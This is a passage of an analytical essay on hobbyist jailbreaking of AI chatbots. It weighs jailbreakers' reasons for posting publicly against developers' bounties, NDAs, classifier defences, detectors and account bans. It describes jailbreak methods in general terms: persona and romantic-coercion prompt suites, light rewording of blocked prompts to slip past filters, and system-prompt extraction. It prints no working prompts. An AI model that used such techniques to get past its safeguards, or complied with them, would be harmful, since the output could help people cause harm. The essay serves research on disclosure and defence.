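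Defenders and academics use what hobbyists publish. Inie and colleagues describe how developers, who badly needed people skilled at jailbreaking, came to use the collections of a few very active users as a resource. A professional tester in the study admitted that the team had started with a formal academic method and ended up doing "what literally every Twitter user has been doing". Liu and colleagues, whose work the study summarises, sorted 78 prompts from JailbreakChat into ten patterns. John V told Latent Space that several AI security start-ups collect posts from the BASI server to build their products. Pliny says that some developers have trained their models on L1B3RT4S and that those models are now harder to jailbreak with a single message, though a few more steps in the conversation are usually enough.

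This is the best supported of the six justifications, partly because so much of the evidence comes from defenders. The objection is that attackers get an open collection on the same day as defenders, who would still get most of the benefit if it were released later. A researcher sorting jailbreaks into patterns, or a start-up collecting examples for a detector, can use prompts that are three months old, at least if hobbyists still mostly rewrite existing jailbreaks, as they did in 2023.

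Pliny seems to accept this. Pliny told Latent Space that they had cleared about half of the eight levels in Anthropic's public contest to break its classifiers when a bug in the interface let them pass the rest with an old answer. Anthropic fixed the bug, announced that nobody had won yet and invited people to keep trying. Pliny refused to continue unless the company released the jailbreaks it was collecting from participants. Anthropic offered prize money instead, and Pliny sat out. But Pliny did not insist on immediate release. Pliny said that contributors deserve to see the results of their collective work, and that "it can be on delay". Pliny also lent their name to a part of HackAPrompt, a prompt-hacking competition, on the sole condition that the organisers publish the data, which they did.

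BT6 is willing to accept some work whose data it cannot release, despite its reputation for refusing it. John V told Latent Space that its members push for open data but are "open source up until we can't be", and will accept a contract that forbids publication if that is the only way to test the newest systems.

The people who argue most loudly for openness could accept an embargo that ends in publication, but they reject letting a developer keep the material private permanently. They also object for a practical reason. A private report normally reaches one company, so other developers whose models have the same weakness don't learn about it.

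### Whether attackers gain anything

Hobbyists also defend immediate posting by saying it does little harm. Pliny told TWiT that a malicious person whose jailbreak stopped working would "just switch to the open source model" and adapt it to the task. Anybody with some skill can remove the refusals from an open-weight model. Pliny would rather put the controls in the physical world, for example by restricting the sale of methamphetamine ingredients, as governments already do.

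The strength of this argument depends on the request. A jailbreak adds almost nothing if it produces a drug recipe that has circulated for decades. But a leading model may be much better than any downloadable model at finding unknown flaws in widely used software. Pliny conceded that it might be "a different story" if the leading companies were so far ahead of open models that they could keep control. The disagreement is therefore about the size of the gap, which has to be assessed separately for each kind of harm and each generation of models.

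The argument also depends on the attacker being skilled. Pliny told Latent Space that "any, you know, seasoned attacker" would quickly change models, which is probably right, but such an attacker has little use for a published template. A template is most useful to people who could not have written it and would not know how to strip the refusals from an open model. A forum like r/ClaudeAIJailbreak, where almost everybody comes to read, presumably has plenty of such visitors. Most of them mean no harm, but the concern is the few who do, and they need not be skilled.

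Restricting ingredients is a good idea for threats that require them, but malware doesn't. Pliny said malware would be very hard to prevent once people have capable open models without safeguards. That may be a reason to worry about open models, but a second source of help, such as a jailbroken model, could still do harm.

This justification is also in some tension with the general enthusiasm for jailbreaking. If a jailbroken model offers only what people can easily get elsewhere, then posting the jailbreak does little for the frustrated chemist, and exploring what Pliny calls the dark corners of the models would turn up nothing worth knowing. The claim that dishonest users gain nothing becomes less convincing as the freed capability becomes more valuable to honest users. Showing whether dishonest users have gained anything from published jailbreaks would take incident records and experiments,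 and the interviews contain neither.

### Freeing the model

Pliny told Latent Space that liberation is central to the work: "It's what motivates me." Pliny means the user's freedom as well as the model's, and expects that as people hand over more of their thinking to AI, the two will form a kind of symbiosis in which one's freedom depends on the other's. In 2024, Pliny gave VentureBeat a more cautious reason, that removing the "chains" might make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely.

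Ackles and Whitson think the language of liberation is misleading, at least for persona jailbreaks, which get a model to act as a character who is willing to comply. They compare these with iPhone jailbreaks, the source of the term, which give owners access to a file system that was already there beneath the manufacturer's restrictions. A persona jailbreak gives the model that the developer trained a new identity, written by the prompt's author, and doesn't uncover anything hidden underneath. Ackles and Whitson take this view from Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who describe a language model as playing whatever role the conversation suggests, with no true self behind the roles.

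Ackles and Whitson use the example of a suite of prompts for Claude that is widely discussed on r/ClaudeAIJailbreak. The prompts cast the model as someone who is in love with the user and sees any refusal as a betrayal. Ackles and Whitson compare the wording, line by line, with tactics that the sociologist Evan Stark identified in abusive relationships, such as threats to leave and demands presented as affection. They argue that demanding unconditional obedience from a model is hard to reconcile with setting it free. Their argument does not depend on whether a model can suffer or what people who write such prompts intend, and they take no position on either question.

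A jailbreaker could use the role-playing account as a defense. If a model has no true self, then the polite assistant is also a role, written by a company, and a jailbreak only replaces one role with another. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that only jailbreakers impose identities on models, but it also means that a jailbreak can't liberate the model, because there is no true self to free. The jailbreaker can then appeal only to the user's freedom, which is the protest argument again.

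A second possible answer is that the critique covers too little. Ackles and Whitson closely read one version of one suite and warn that not all their conclusions apply to other kinds of jailbreak. Pliny's templates don't all depend on a romantic character, and Pliny told TWiT that the aim is to move the model away from its usual assistant persona. Pliny also complained that independent researchers can rarely get access to a base model, which its developer has not yet trained to behave as an assistant. A base model would be a closer equivalent of the iPhone's hidden file system, but a prompt cannot turn a trained model back into one. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), and the new behaviour ends when the prompt is removed.

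Pliny's argument about sentient AI has another weakness. If models might one day resent how people treated them, frightening a model into compliance would seem to give it at least as much reason for resentment as training it to refuse. During testing, a voice model once told Pliny that it was trapped and wanted Pliny to feel its pain. Pliny told TWiT this story to show how such conversations can disturb a user, not as proof that the model was a prisoner.

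Early jailbreakers seem to have thought little about freeing the model. Inie and colleagues catalogued the metaphors their participants used, and the most common was a fortress, with walls to get around and guards to get past. Another category, the model as a captive or servant, had three examples. Two were about forcing or subjugating the model, and only one, a remark about how hard it is to get the model to "break out", sounds like a rescue.

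### Fun, credit and explicit content

Interviewers have also heard motives that nobody offers as a justification. The most common is enjoyment. When Inie and colleagues asked 28 people why they did it, more than half described it simply as fun. (The researchers deliberately avoided exact counts.) One replied, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Others mentioned curiosity, and one described falling into a sort of trance for an hour or two over something they had not planned to test. Between seven and 13 said they were also concerned about harm.

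Published accounts from the time have the same tone. In December 2022 the programmer Simon Willison shared a game of getting ChatGPT to misbehave because it had been "making me howl with laughter". Albert told Metz that getting an answer the model would otherwise have refused was like unlocking the next level of a video game. Jenna Burrell, then research director at the institute Data & Society, placed this in a tradition going back to the 1950s, when people began to hack the telephone system, and called most of it "playful hacker behavior".

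Many participants in Inie and colleagues' study also mentioned social recognition, and one recalled a tweet that about 100,000 people had seen. Another hoped to be hired to do this work full time. One, a former improvisational actor, treated posting and answering replies as a performance. Pliny, whose paid testing clients include AI companies, says getting wealthy was never the goal and that they have turned down plenty of tempting offers. But Pliny enjoys winning. "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," they told VentureBeat, and called each new jailbreak "a personal victory" over the researchers and resources on the other side.

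Sexual content is probably a larger motive than the interviews suggest. Spiritual Spell, who wrote the suite that Ackles and Whitson analysed, says in *Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) that the only reason for taking up jailbreaking was that an AI game master would not write "naughty stuff". Pride became a motive later, when other people insisted that Claude was unbreakable and Spiritual Spell "took that personally". The many explicit role-plays that Piet and colleagues found suggest that plenty of others started the same way, even if few would mention it first in an interview.

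None of this refutes the justifications. A jailbreaker can enjoy the work and still be right that the public should know about a weakness, and 1990s hackers built careers on findings that were useful to everyone. But the other motives better predict what people will do. Credit usually goes to whoever posts first, and Inie and colleagues found that prompts are fragile because companies keep updating their models. A finder who waits 90 days risks seeing somebody else post the same jailbreak or finding that it no longer works, which may explain the hurry better than any of the six justifications.

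The community does little to discourage people from publishing jailbreaks at once. Only one participant in the study, P10, reported negative feedback about posting them, and only once, from someone who thought P10 was turning jailbreaks into a new craze. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to crimes, and they set out to study people who shared their work openly. Their description of jailbreaking as non-malicious therefore applies to that group and does not show what readers of the posts intend.

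### Who wants the flaw fixed

The justifications often appear together, sometimes in the same interview, but they lead people to want different things from the developer. Kumar wanted OpenAI to repair the weakness and was glad when it seemed to have done so. Someone protesting against a content rule wants the weakness left in place, because repairing it restores the rule. Someone who values open testing may not care much whether it is repaired, provided that the data stays public. Someone who jailbreaks for the challenge may welcome a repair because it gives them a new problem to solve.

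Even the two people who most wanted the public to see safeguards fail hoped for different results. P10 wanted people to be more afraid of powerful AI and less willing to trust a company that claims to control it. P10 cared whether a model's makers can stop it from doing something when they try, not whether it says racist things. Pliny concludes from the same failures that developers should stop trying so hard to restrict models, give people freer ones and explore them as fast as possible.

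Pliny's position looked contradictory in 2024, when they told VentureBeat both that the chains should come off and that jailbreaking helps to get dangerous flaws patched. The Latent Space interview partly resolves this. BT6 tries to avoid work that would restrict what a model will say, but it does look for weaknesses that could hurt the user, such as an AI agent that can be tricked into leaking credit card details. It advises clients to fix the surrounding system before they retrain the model. Pliny also told TWiT that they had made "plenty of responsible disclosures". The interviewer did not ask what these concerned, but someone with these views could report a data leak privately and immediately publish a way around a refusal without contradicting themselves.

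This division leaves out the case that worries developers most, in which the model does exactly what its user wants and someone else is harmed. Pliny leaves that problem to real-world controls such as pharmacies and the police, while developers regard preventing it as a large part of what safeguards are for. A better reporting form would not settle that disagreement, but it might well have satisfied Kumar, who had asked for a bug bounty.

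## What private reporting offers a hobbyist

Whether a developer has a suitable channel for a hobbyist to report a jailbreak privately depends mostly on what the jailbreak unblocks. OpenAI and Anthropic offer tens of thousands of dollars for one that gets a model to help with biological weapons, provided the finder has joined a private programme and signed an NDA. A hobbyist whose jailbreak produces explicit fiction or a drug recipe will usually find an email address or a feedback button at best.

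Even the paid programmes are recent. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported in August 2024 that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. That was slightly too strong, because Anthropic was already rewarding some invited researchers, according to *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, a notice from HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounties. But a hobbyist without an invitation could not take part.

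### Where a report would go

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all run bug bounties, and some pay very well for ordinary security flaws. OpenAI raised its top payment to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Meta's *Payout guidelines* list up to $300,000 for some attacks.

Jailbreaks usually don't qualify for bug bounties. Anthropic excluded them from its general bounty in a policy dated 7 May 2026, along with harmful content and hallucinations, because that bounty is for flaws in its infrastructure and code. Meta rewards flaws in its language models that threaten privacy or security, such as a way to extract training data. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems that also excludes jailbreaks. The bounty covers attacks in which an outsider plants text that hijacks a user's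 AI agent, if the attacks work at least half the time. OpenAI may make an exception for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix, but not for a jailbreak that makes the model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find.

The bounties therefore pay mainly for weaknesses that let someone attack the user, similar to those BT6 looks for, and rarely for ways around restrictions on the user.

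Anthropic also wants to hear about jailbreaks outside the bounty. In the same policy, it gives an email address for them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) lists a different address. The company promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but it isn't clear whether this promise covers jailbreaks sent by email.

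Google opened a separate bounty for its AI products, with a top reward of $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The bounty excluded jailbreaks, but Google encouraged people to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two reporting routes available inside Google's products. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which produces no acknowledgement. The other is a form for reporting illegal content, and Google warns that filling it in does not guarantee action. Both work only for complaints about a particular answer and have no room to explain a method that would produce hundreds of others.

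SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to a safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of several extremely harmful answers. The screenshots included redacted evidence of clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. This is one report to one company, and the company may have acted on it without telling anyone. But a finder who gets no answer cannot know whether the jailbreak still works, and so cannot tell when it would be safe to publish.

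### What a jailbreak can earn

The developers' paid programmes focus on universal jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one in 2024, when its programme also covered cyberattacks. The next year, it offered up to $25,000 for breaking classifiers it had not yet released, and kept entry by invitation so that it could give participants timely feedback (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI was also offering $25,000 by the spring of 2026. In July, it doubled the reward to $50,000 and made its temporary programme ongoing, with applications open at any time (OpenAI, 2026).

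The money is hard to win. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that, in a new chat, got the model to answer five biology questions without triggering moderation. Only the first person to succeed would earn the full $25,000, though OpenAI could award smaller sums for partial success. A hobbyist whose jailbreak worked on almost everything except biology would earn nothing.

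Hobbyists can also earn money without a developer's invitation. 0DIN is a third-party bounty program for flaws in many companies' models, and its *Program Scope* lists rewards from $500 to $15,000. For several of those models, 0DIN does not accept jailbreaks that only produce information about illegal drugs, so Pliny's favourite test, the methamphetamine recipe, would earn nothing for those models. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company, which runs the contests on the Gray Swan Discord server, offered $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models.

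The table compares what the five developers offer someone who wants to report a jailbreak directly.

| Developer and type of jailbreak | Channel | Top reward | Can the finder publish? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: CBRN weapons | Private bounty, by application | $25,000 (in 2025) | Only with Anthropic's consent, under an NDA | Anthropic; Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| Anthropic: cyberattacks with Fable 5 | HackerOne programme, open to anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing; no NDA | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
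| Anthropic: other | Email | None stated | No terms specific to jailbreaks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: biological weapons | Private bounty, by application | $50,000 | No, under an NDA | OpenAI; OpenAI |
| OpenAI: other | Safety Bug Bounty, in exceptional cases | Case by case | No terms specific to jailbreaks | OpenAI |
| Google | Feedback button or legal form | None | No terms specific to jailbreaks | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
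| Meta | General feedback, outside the bounty | None | No terms specific to jailbreaks | Meta; Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| SpaceXAI | Email | None | No terms specific to jailbreaks | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |

### What the finder has to sign

The programmes with the highest rewards also have the strictest terms. OpenAI's NDA covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication. Anthropic forbids participants in its CBRN programme from disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme without express consent, even after the company has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both restrictions as indefinite. Someone who signs one of these NDAs may therefore never be able to publish, whereas coordinated disclosure would only delay publication.

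Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, sees no reason for people to accept such terms just to tell a company about its faults, perhaps without pay. The objection is particularly strong for a hobbyist who already has a jailbreak. OpenAI's applicants sign them before joining the platform where they submit their work, so they accept the restrictions without knowing whether they will earn anything.

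Barton-Cooper and Gleave found similar complaints on the forum Hacker News after OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 programme. Commenters objected that participants have no recourse if OpenAI rejects a submission, and that people outside the programme have no responsible way to report. One interested person wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". These comments show that NDAs put some people off, but not how many, or whether any of them had a jailbreak to report.

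The NDAs may also prevent a finder from warning other companies. If a jailbreak submitted to OpenAI also works on Google's model, it is unclear whether the finder may tell Google. Anthropic, by contrast, promises never to stop researchers who find an ordinary security flaw from reporting a similar flaw elsewhere.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks is much closer to coordinated disclosure. Quartz (2026) reported the plan in early July, after the US government intervened over a Fable 5 jailbreak, and Anthropic then opened the programme on HackerOne. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, report it to other affected developers, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing, so Anthropic offers money or the right to publish, depending on the subject of the jailbreak, but not both.

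### The risk of a ban or a lawsuit

Testing itself carries some risk, because trying to get harmful answers out of a model violates developers' usage policies. Safe harbour, which is meant to remove that risk, may not cover jailbreaks. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its bounty policy, which puts jailbreaks out of scope. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* contains the same promise and also excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". A hobbyist could take the invitation to email jailbreaks as permission to look for them, but could not rely on that, since Anthropic alone decides who has acted in good faith. The promise also doesn't mention account bans, which are probably a more realistic worry for a hobbyist than a lawsuit.

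Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn about the legal risk but cite no case in which a developer sued a jailbreaker. Even so, a private report can make a hobbyist easier to identify. Participants in Anthropic's general bounty must test from accounts registered to a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne name to their requests. A Reddit poster can use a pseudonym, although the developer may still find the account in its logs.

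The conditions for safe harbour also weaken the threat of publication, which Schneier thought made private reporting work. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. But researchers must wait for the company's written confirmation before they reveal even that a flaw exists, and Anthropic sets itself no deadline for confirming. Reports must also be unconditional and free of threats. A researcher might therefore lose safe harbour, even for an ordinary software flaw, by warning Anthropic that silence would lead to publication, as rain forest puppy warned vendors in a disclosure policy.

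### Why developers treat jailbreaks separately

OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its first public bounty in 2023 because problems with model safety "do not fit well within a bug bounty program", as quoted in *Openai bug bounty chatgpt no jailbreak*, a copy of a report by The Verge. OpenAI explained that these problems are not individual flaws, and Google similarly argues that fixing them takes long-term work. A bounty normally pays for one bug, which the company then fixes, and Anthropic pays only once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. Hobbyists who rewrite an existing jailbreak can produce dozens of versions of what may be a single weakness, and a company would struggle to decide which ones to reward.

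Sorting reports also takes a lot of work. Meta received nearly 10,000 reports in 2024 and paid for nearly 600 of them, or about 6%, according to *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). The share of useful reports might be even lower for jailbreaks, since anyone with a chat window can look for one. This is a good reason to limit who can claim a reward, but not to go without a form where people can describe a jailbreak.

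Some jailbreaks may not be worth reporting. Google (2023) put a harmful answer out of scope if the same answer was already available online, because it saw no reason to pay for such a finding. Pliny similarly argues that a jailbreak often gives attackers nothing new, but concludes that there is no reason to keep it private.

The case for confidentiality is strongest for dangerous jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs address a serious risk, because a participant who published before the fix could help someone cause great harm. To prove that a jailbreak gets real help with a weapon, the finder also has to show the company some of that help, which nobody should publish even after the jailbreak stops working. But these risks do not justify forbidding participants to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the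 broader restrictions mainly protect companies' reputations, since a developer that advertises how well its model resisted outside testers would rather not acknowledge a universal jailbreak.

They likewise think Anthropic opened the more generous cyber programme because the Fable 5 affair put it under pressure, not because cyber jailbreaks are less severe. A difference in severity might justify extra caution with biological weapons, where a leaked jailbreak could contribute to harm that no patch would undo. It is harder to see why that difference would justify keeping an NDA in force after the jailbreak is patched.

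Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that fear of lawsuits makes developers reluctant to acknowledge reports. A written record that a company knew about a risk could help someone sue it for negligence. They note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, and later withdrew its support. The testimony is evidence that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that any developer has ignored a jailbreak report for this reason. Understaffing would explain Barton-Cooper's automated reply equally well.

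### The challenge to break Anthropic's classifiers

The terms on offer led to a public dispute in February 2025, when Anthropic invited everyone to attack its Constitutional Classifiers. These are safety classifiers that follow a written list of principles about which content to allow. In an earlier private test, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to break a prototype. They could use any technique to get answers to ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons, but nobody found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defined as one that got detailed answers to all ten.

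The public version had eight levels and required no invitation or application. The top prize was $20,000, according to Jikguard's *Anthropic offers $20,000 to whoever can jailbreak its new AI safety system*. Over five days, participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total. That averages about $15 per hour across all participants, but only those four were paid.

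Pliny had dropped out by then over Anthropic's refusal to release the jailbreaks it was collecting. Anthropic had a plausible reason to refuse while the classifiers were new. In May 2025 it was testing them on another model, Claude Opus 4, and a collection of successful and nearly successful attacks would have been useful to anyone trying to break them. But this is a reason only to delay the release, and Pliny had said a delay would be acceptable. An embargo with a fixed end might have kept Pliny, the best-known hobbyist, in the challenge without extra prize money.

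### How far the terms explain immediate posting

Hobbyists were already in the habit of publishing at once in 2023, when there was no NDA for an ordinary hobbyist to refuse, so NDAs cannot be the original reason for it. The lack of a private reporting channel better explains that period, at least for people like Vaibhav Kumar, who wanted the flaw fixed and asked OpenAI to start paying for such reports. It does not explain why others posted long role-plays that produced explicit text. Most of these people probably never thought of their role-plays as flaws to report, and a developer's bounty would not pay for them today either.

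The terms matter more to the few people who can find a universal jailbreak for something dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers publish on X when the alternative is to keep their findings secret indefinitely. They don't give a number, and both have an interest in better terms, because they find and report jailbreaks themselves. Still, their claim fits Pliny's and BT6's objections to permanent secrecy.

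Money alone does not seem to be enough to persuade hobbyists to report privately. When OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS models in August 2025, it also announced a $500,000 challenge to find new risks in them. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reports that Pliny posted a jailbreak publicly anyway. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI could not have changed the copies people had already downloaded, so an embargo would have protected very little. Pliny's examples, which included a drug and a petrol bomb, also may not have counted as new risks.

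A private report also has to offer the finder something that a public post does not. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and since May 2025 it has accepted reports from people who come across universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media. A hobbyist who posts a serious jailbreak can therefore expect Anthropic to learn about it soon, and does not have to fill in a form or wait for a reply. Posting also brings immediate credit. For someone who does not qualify for a reward, the main reason to report privately is concern about how others might use the jailbreak before the developer fixes it.

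Better terms would probably persuade some of the people who share that concern, who are also the most likely to hold back something dangerous. These terms would not persuade someone who objects to the safeguard itself and does not want it repaired, and they would not reach the many people who post one jailbreak for fun and never look for a reporting policy. Anthropic's cyber programme addresses the main objection to NDAs, but it still asks finders to wait and pays them nothing, so it may attract few hobbyists who were not already willing to report.

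## How developers respond once a jailbreak is public

After a hobbyist posts a jailbreak, the developer can ignore it, dispute that it matters, change the safeguards, act against the person who posted it, or offer that person work. Outsiders often can't tell which it did, because AI developers rarely announce what they have changed.

### Silence and disputes

Shen and colleagues reported their 2023 findings to OpenAI, three other groups that had released models, and the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT. FlowGPT's security team began an investigation. Of the model makers, only LMSYS, a research group, had acknowledged the report by the time the researchers submitted their paper. Yet when the researchers reran the jailbreaks on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released that November, it resisted most of them. They inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard without disclosing it. OpenAI had also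 said nothing about Vaibhav Kumar's jailbreak earlier that year, even as the model's answers changed.

A developer's silence toward the person who found a jailbreak is poor evidence that it has done nothing. Software vendors have to announce a patch because customers need to install it, but a company that runs its own model can change it for everyone without an announcement. Readers might mainly learn from an announcement which jailbreak is worth modifying. However, a finder who hears nothing has little reason to report privately next time, and a business that has built a product on the model cannot tell whether it is still exposed.

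Other developers dispute how serious the jailbreak is. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it placed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far in its mildest category. The developer may well be right, since a screenshot can look alarming even if older models give the same answer. Outsiders can test this by giving those models the same request, but they can't check what the developer's classifiers would have stopped a few messages later. The developer also benefits from rating the jailbreak as mild.

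The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others is partly meant to settle such disputes. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures against the jailbreaks that the scale rates most severe as soon as it has confirmed their severity. An example would be a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks. Anthropic is setting up a round-the-clock team to watch the main channels where people submit jailbreaks. It has set no deadline for milder jailbreaks, which presumably include most of what hobbyists post.

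Developers seem to have made few public replies to jailbreak claims about the newest models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Pliny posted what was presented as Claude Fable 5.2's system prompt, about 950,000 characters long, when the model came out in November 2026. Publishing a system prompt is different from getting a model to produce blocked content, so this is weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a jailbreak of Fable 5.2.

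Developers address jailbreaks in the safety documents they publish with a model. OpenAI's document for GPT-6.2 Astra covers resistance to jailbreaks in two places, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on monitoring the model and enforcing rules against accounts after launch. These documents set out a general position in advance, but a hobbyist who posts a jailbreak the next day may not get an answer about it.

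### Blocking the post and its variants

The simplest repair is to block the posted text. OpenAI did this to Pliny's GPT-4o prompt in 2024, though Pliny found that small rewordings usually made such prompts work again. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023. After OpenAI's update of 6 November that year, about 71% of the known prompts they tested had success rates below 0.1, but rewording a tenth of the text in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 0.477 to 0.857.

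Shen and colleagues tried three separate filters, and the best, OpenAI's moderation tool, lowered the jailbreaks' average success rate by only 0.091. Anthropic's later classifiers did far better in the company's own tests, but those tests used different models and prompts.

Developers can also update a small, separate classifier far more often than they can retrain the main model. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

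A developer may not need many examples of a jailbreak to defend against it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started from a single example of each type of jailbreak, had a language model write many similar ones, and trained a classifier on them. This reduced the attack success rate (the share of prohibited requests that the model answers) by a factor of more than 240 for jailbreaks of the same type and more than 15 for less similar ones. A jailbreak that had worked half the time would then work about 0.2% of the time in its original form and about 3% in a more distant version.

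Developers benefit from needing only one good example of a jailbreak, but this does not favour publication over private reporting. An email supplies the example as well as a post on X does. Publication adds something only if the developer would have ignored an email, or if other people who vary the published jailbreak find versions that the developer's own variations would have missed.

Over a longer period, a detector can keep up with new jailbreaks by retraining on its own labels, as Piet and colleagues found with one they updated every week. Because jailbreaks are rare, they judged their detectors mainly by how many jailbreaks each missed while wrongly flagging very few harmless prompts. At the rate they found in real conversations, a million prompts would contain roughly 2,700 jailbreaks, and a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would stop nearly 10,000 harmless ones.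 At 0.1%, it would stop about 1,000. At that lower rate, the detector that was never retrained missed about 4% of jailbreaks, or 110 per million prompts, while the one retrained weekly missed 0.3%, or about eight. Having people label every new prompt instead worked no better.

Retraining the detector to keep up with new jailbreaks took little compute because it was a small model, with three billion parameters. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the retrained detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, while PromptGuard, a ready-made detector that the researchers used for comparison, missed 13.1%.

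These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it. A hobbyist working on a live model, by contrast, tries version after version and posts the one that gets through. A detector that learns from its own labels can also go wrong if it labels a completely new kind of jailbreak as harmless and then trains on that mistake.

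Piet and colleagues therefore added the monitor described earlier. It missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained detector (4.1% at an error rate of 1%), but it caught some unfamiliar ones that the detector missed. Because it acts only after the model has given a harmful answer, it is better suited to alerting staff than to preventing a jailbreak's first use.

Developers may later loosen even a fix that works well, because it can also block honest users' requests. Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier it trained after the private Fable 5 report, to reduce false alarms. In August 2026 the company adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic wanted to give medical researchers wider access, but warned that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help they could not find elsewhere. Each time a developer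 loosens a classifier like this, it has to check that old jailbreaks have not started working again, and hobbyists can run the same check with prompts they have saved.

A developer can repair only its own model, but the same jailbreak may work on others. In July 2026, researchers at the company Mindgard found that a jailbreak used to make ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent images also worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). If one developer fixes such a jailbreak quietly, the other may not learn that its model has the same problem. A public post would reach both developers, but it would also reach people who want to make such images.

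### Bans, new terms and job offers

Developers can also act against a user's account. Grok's developer now calls itself SpaceXSI. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, allow it to suspend or delete an account without notice if it decides, at its sole discretion, that the user broke its rules or could cause harm. Anyone it has removed may not use the service again, though users can appeal by email.

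It is hard to find out how often developers ban hobbyists for publishing jailbreaks, because companies have little reason to announce these bans. A banned user may open another account, and the ban comes too late to stop the post from spreading, since readers who copied the prompt still have it.

Bans make more sense against people who use a jailbreak to do harm. A public post can help the developer find them, because many users will paste the text unchanged. A company that keeps logs can search them for that text and review the accounts that sent it. Someone who wrote a new jailbreak and told nobody would be harder to find. The search will also turn up many curious people and researchers, so banning every match would punish some of the people most likely to report the next flaw.

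PiunikaWeb (2025) reported in December that X's new terms, due to take effect on 15 January 2026, would explicitly forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection meant to override safety controls, and that users who broke the rule could lose their accounts. X's terms apply to people who use Grok inside X because SpaceXSI's own terms do not cover them.

Many hobbyists announce their jailbreaks on X, including those for other companies' models. It isn't clear whether the rule covers those posts or only attempts to manipulate X's own services. Pliny, who drew attention to the change, was still posting on X ten months after it was due to take effect, when the Fable 5.2 system prompt appeared there, so X does not seem to have used the rule to drive away the best-known jailbreaker. Someone with a smaller following and no public supporters might still worry about it.

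Some jailbreakers end up working for a developer. Alex Albert, who ran JailbreakChat as a student, later joined Anthropic, and Mowshowitz lists Albert as part of its Claude relations staff in November 2026. The jailbreaks on Albert's site were mainly for ChatGPT, a competitor's product. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees hoped to be hired, and Albert's career makes that hope look less far-fetched, though one case does not show that publishing jailbreaks is a reliable way to get a job.

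Developers can invite people who find jailbreaks to keep testing, which is cheaper than hiring them. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it offered Pliny prize money, and it also does so through its unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks. Finders who accept the terms may report their next jailbreak to the developer first, but the invitation doesn't address the one already posted.

### Why Reddit banned a jailbreak forum

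The platforms that host jailbreaks can remove them whether or not the developer asks. The clearest case is the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had about 13,500 members in 2023 and supplied 225 of the 1,405 jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' study. Reddit banned it on the morning of 18 December 2025, when it had more than 229,000 members, according to PiunikaWeb. Users complained that they had received no warning.

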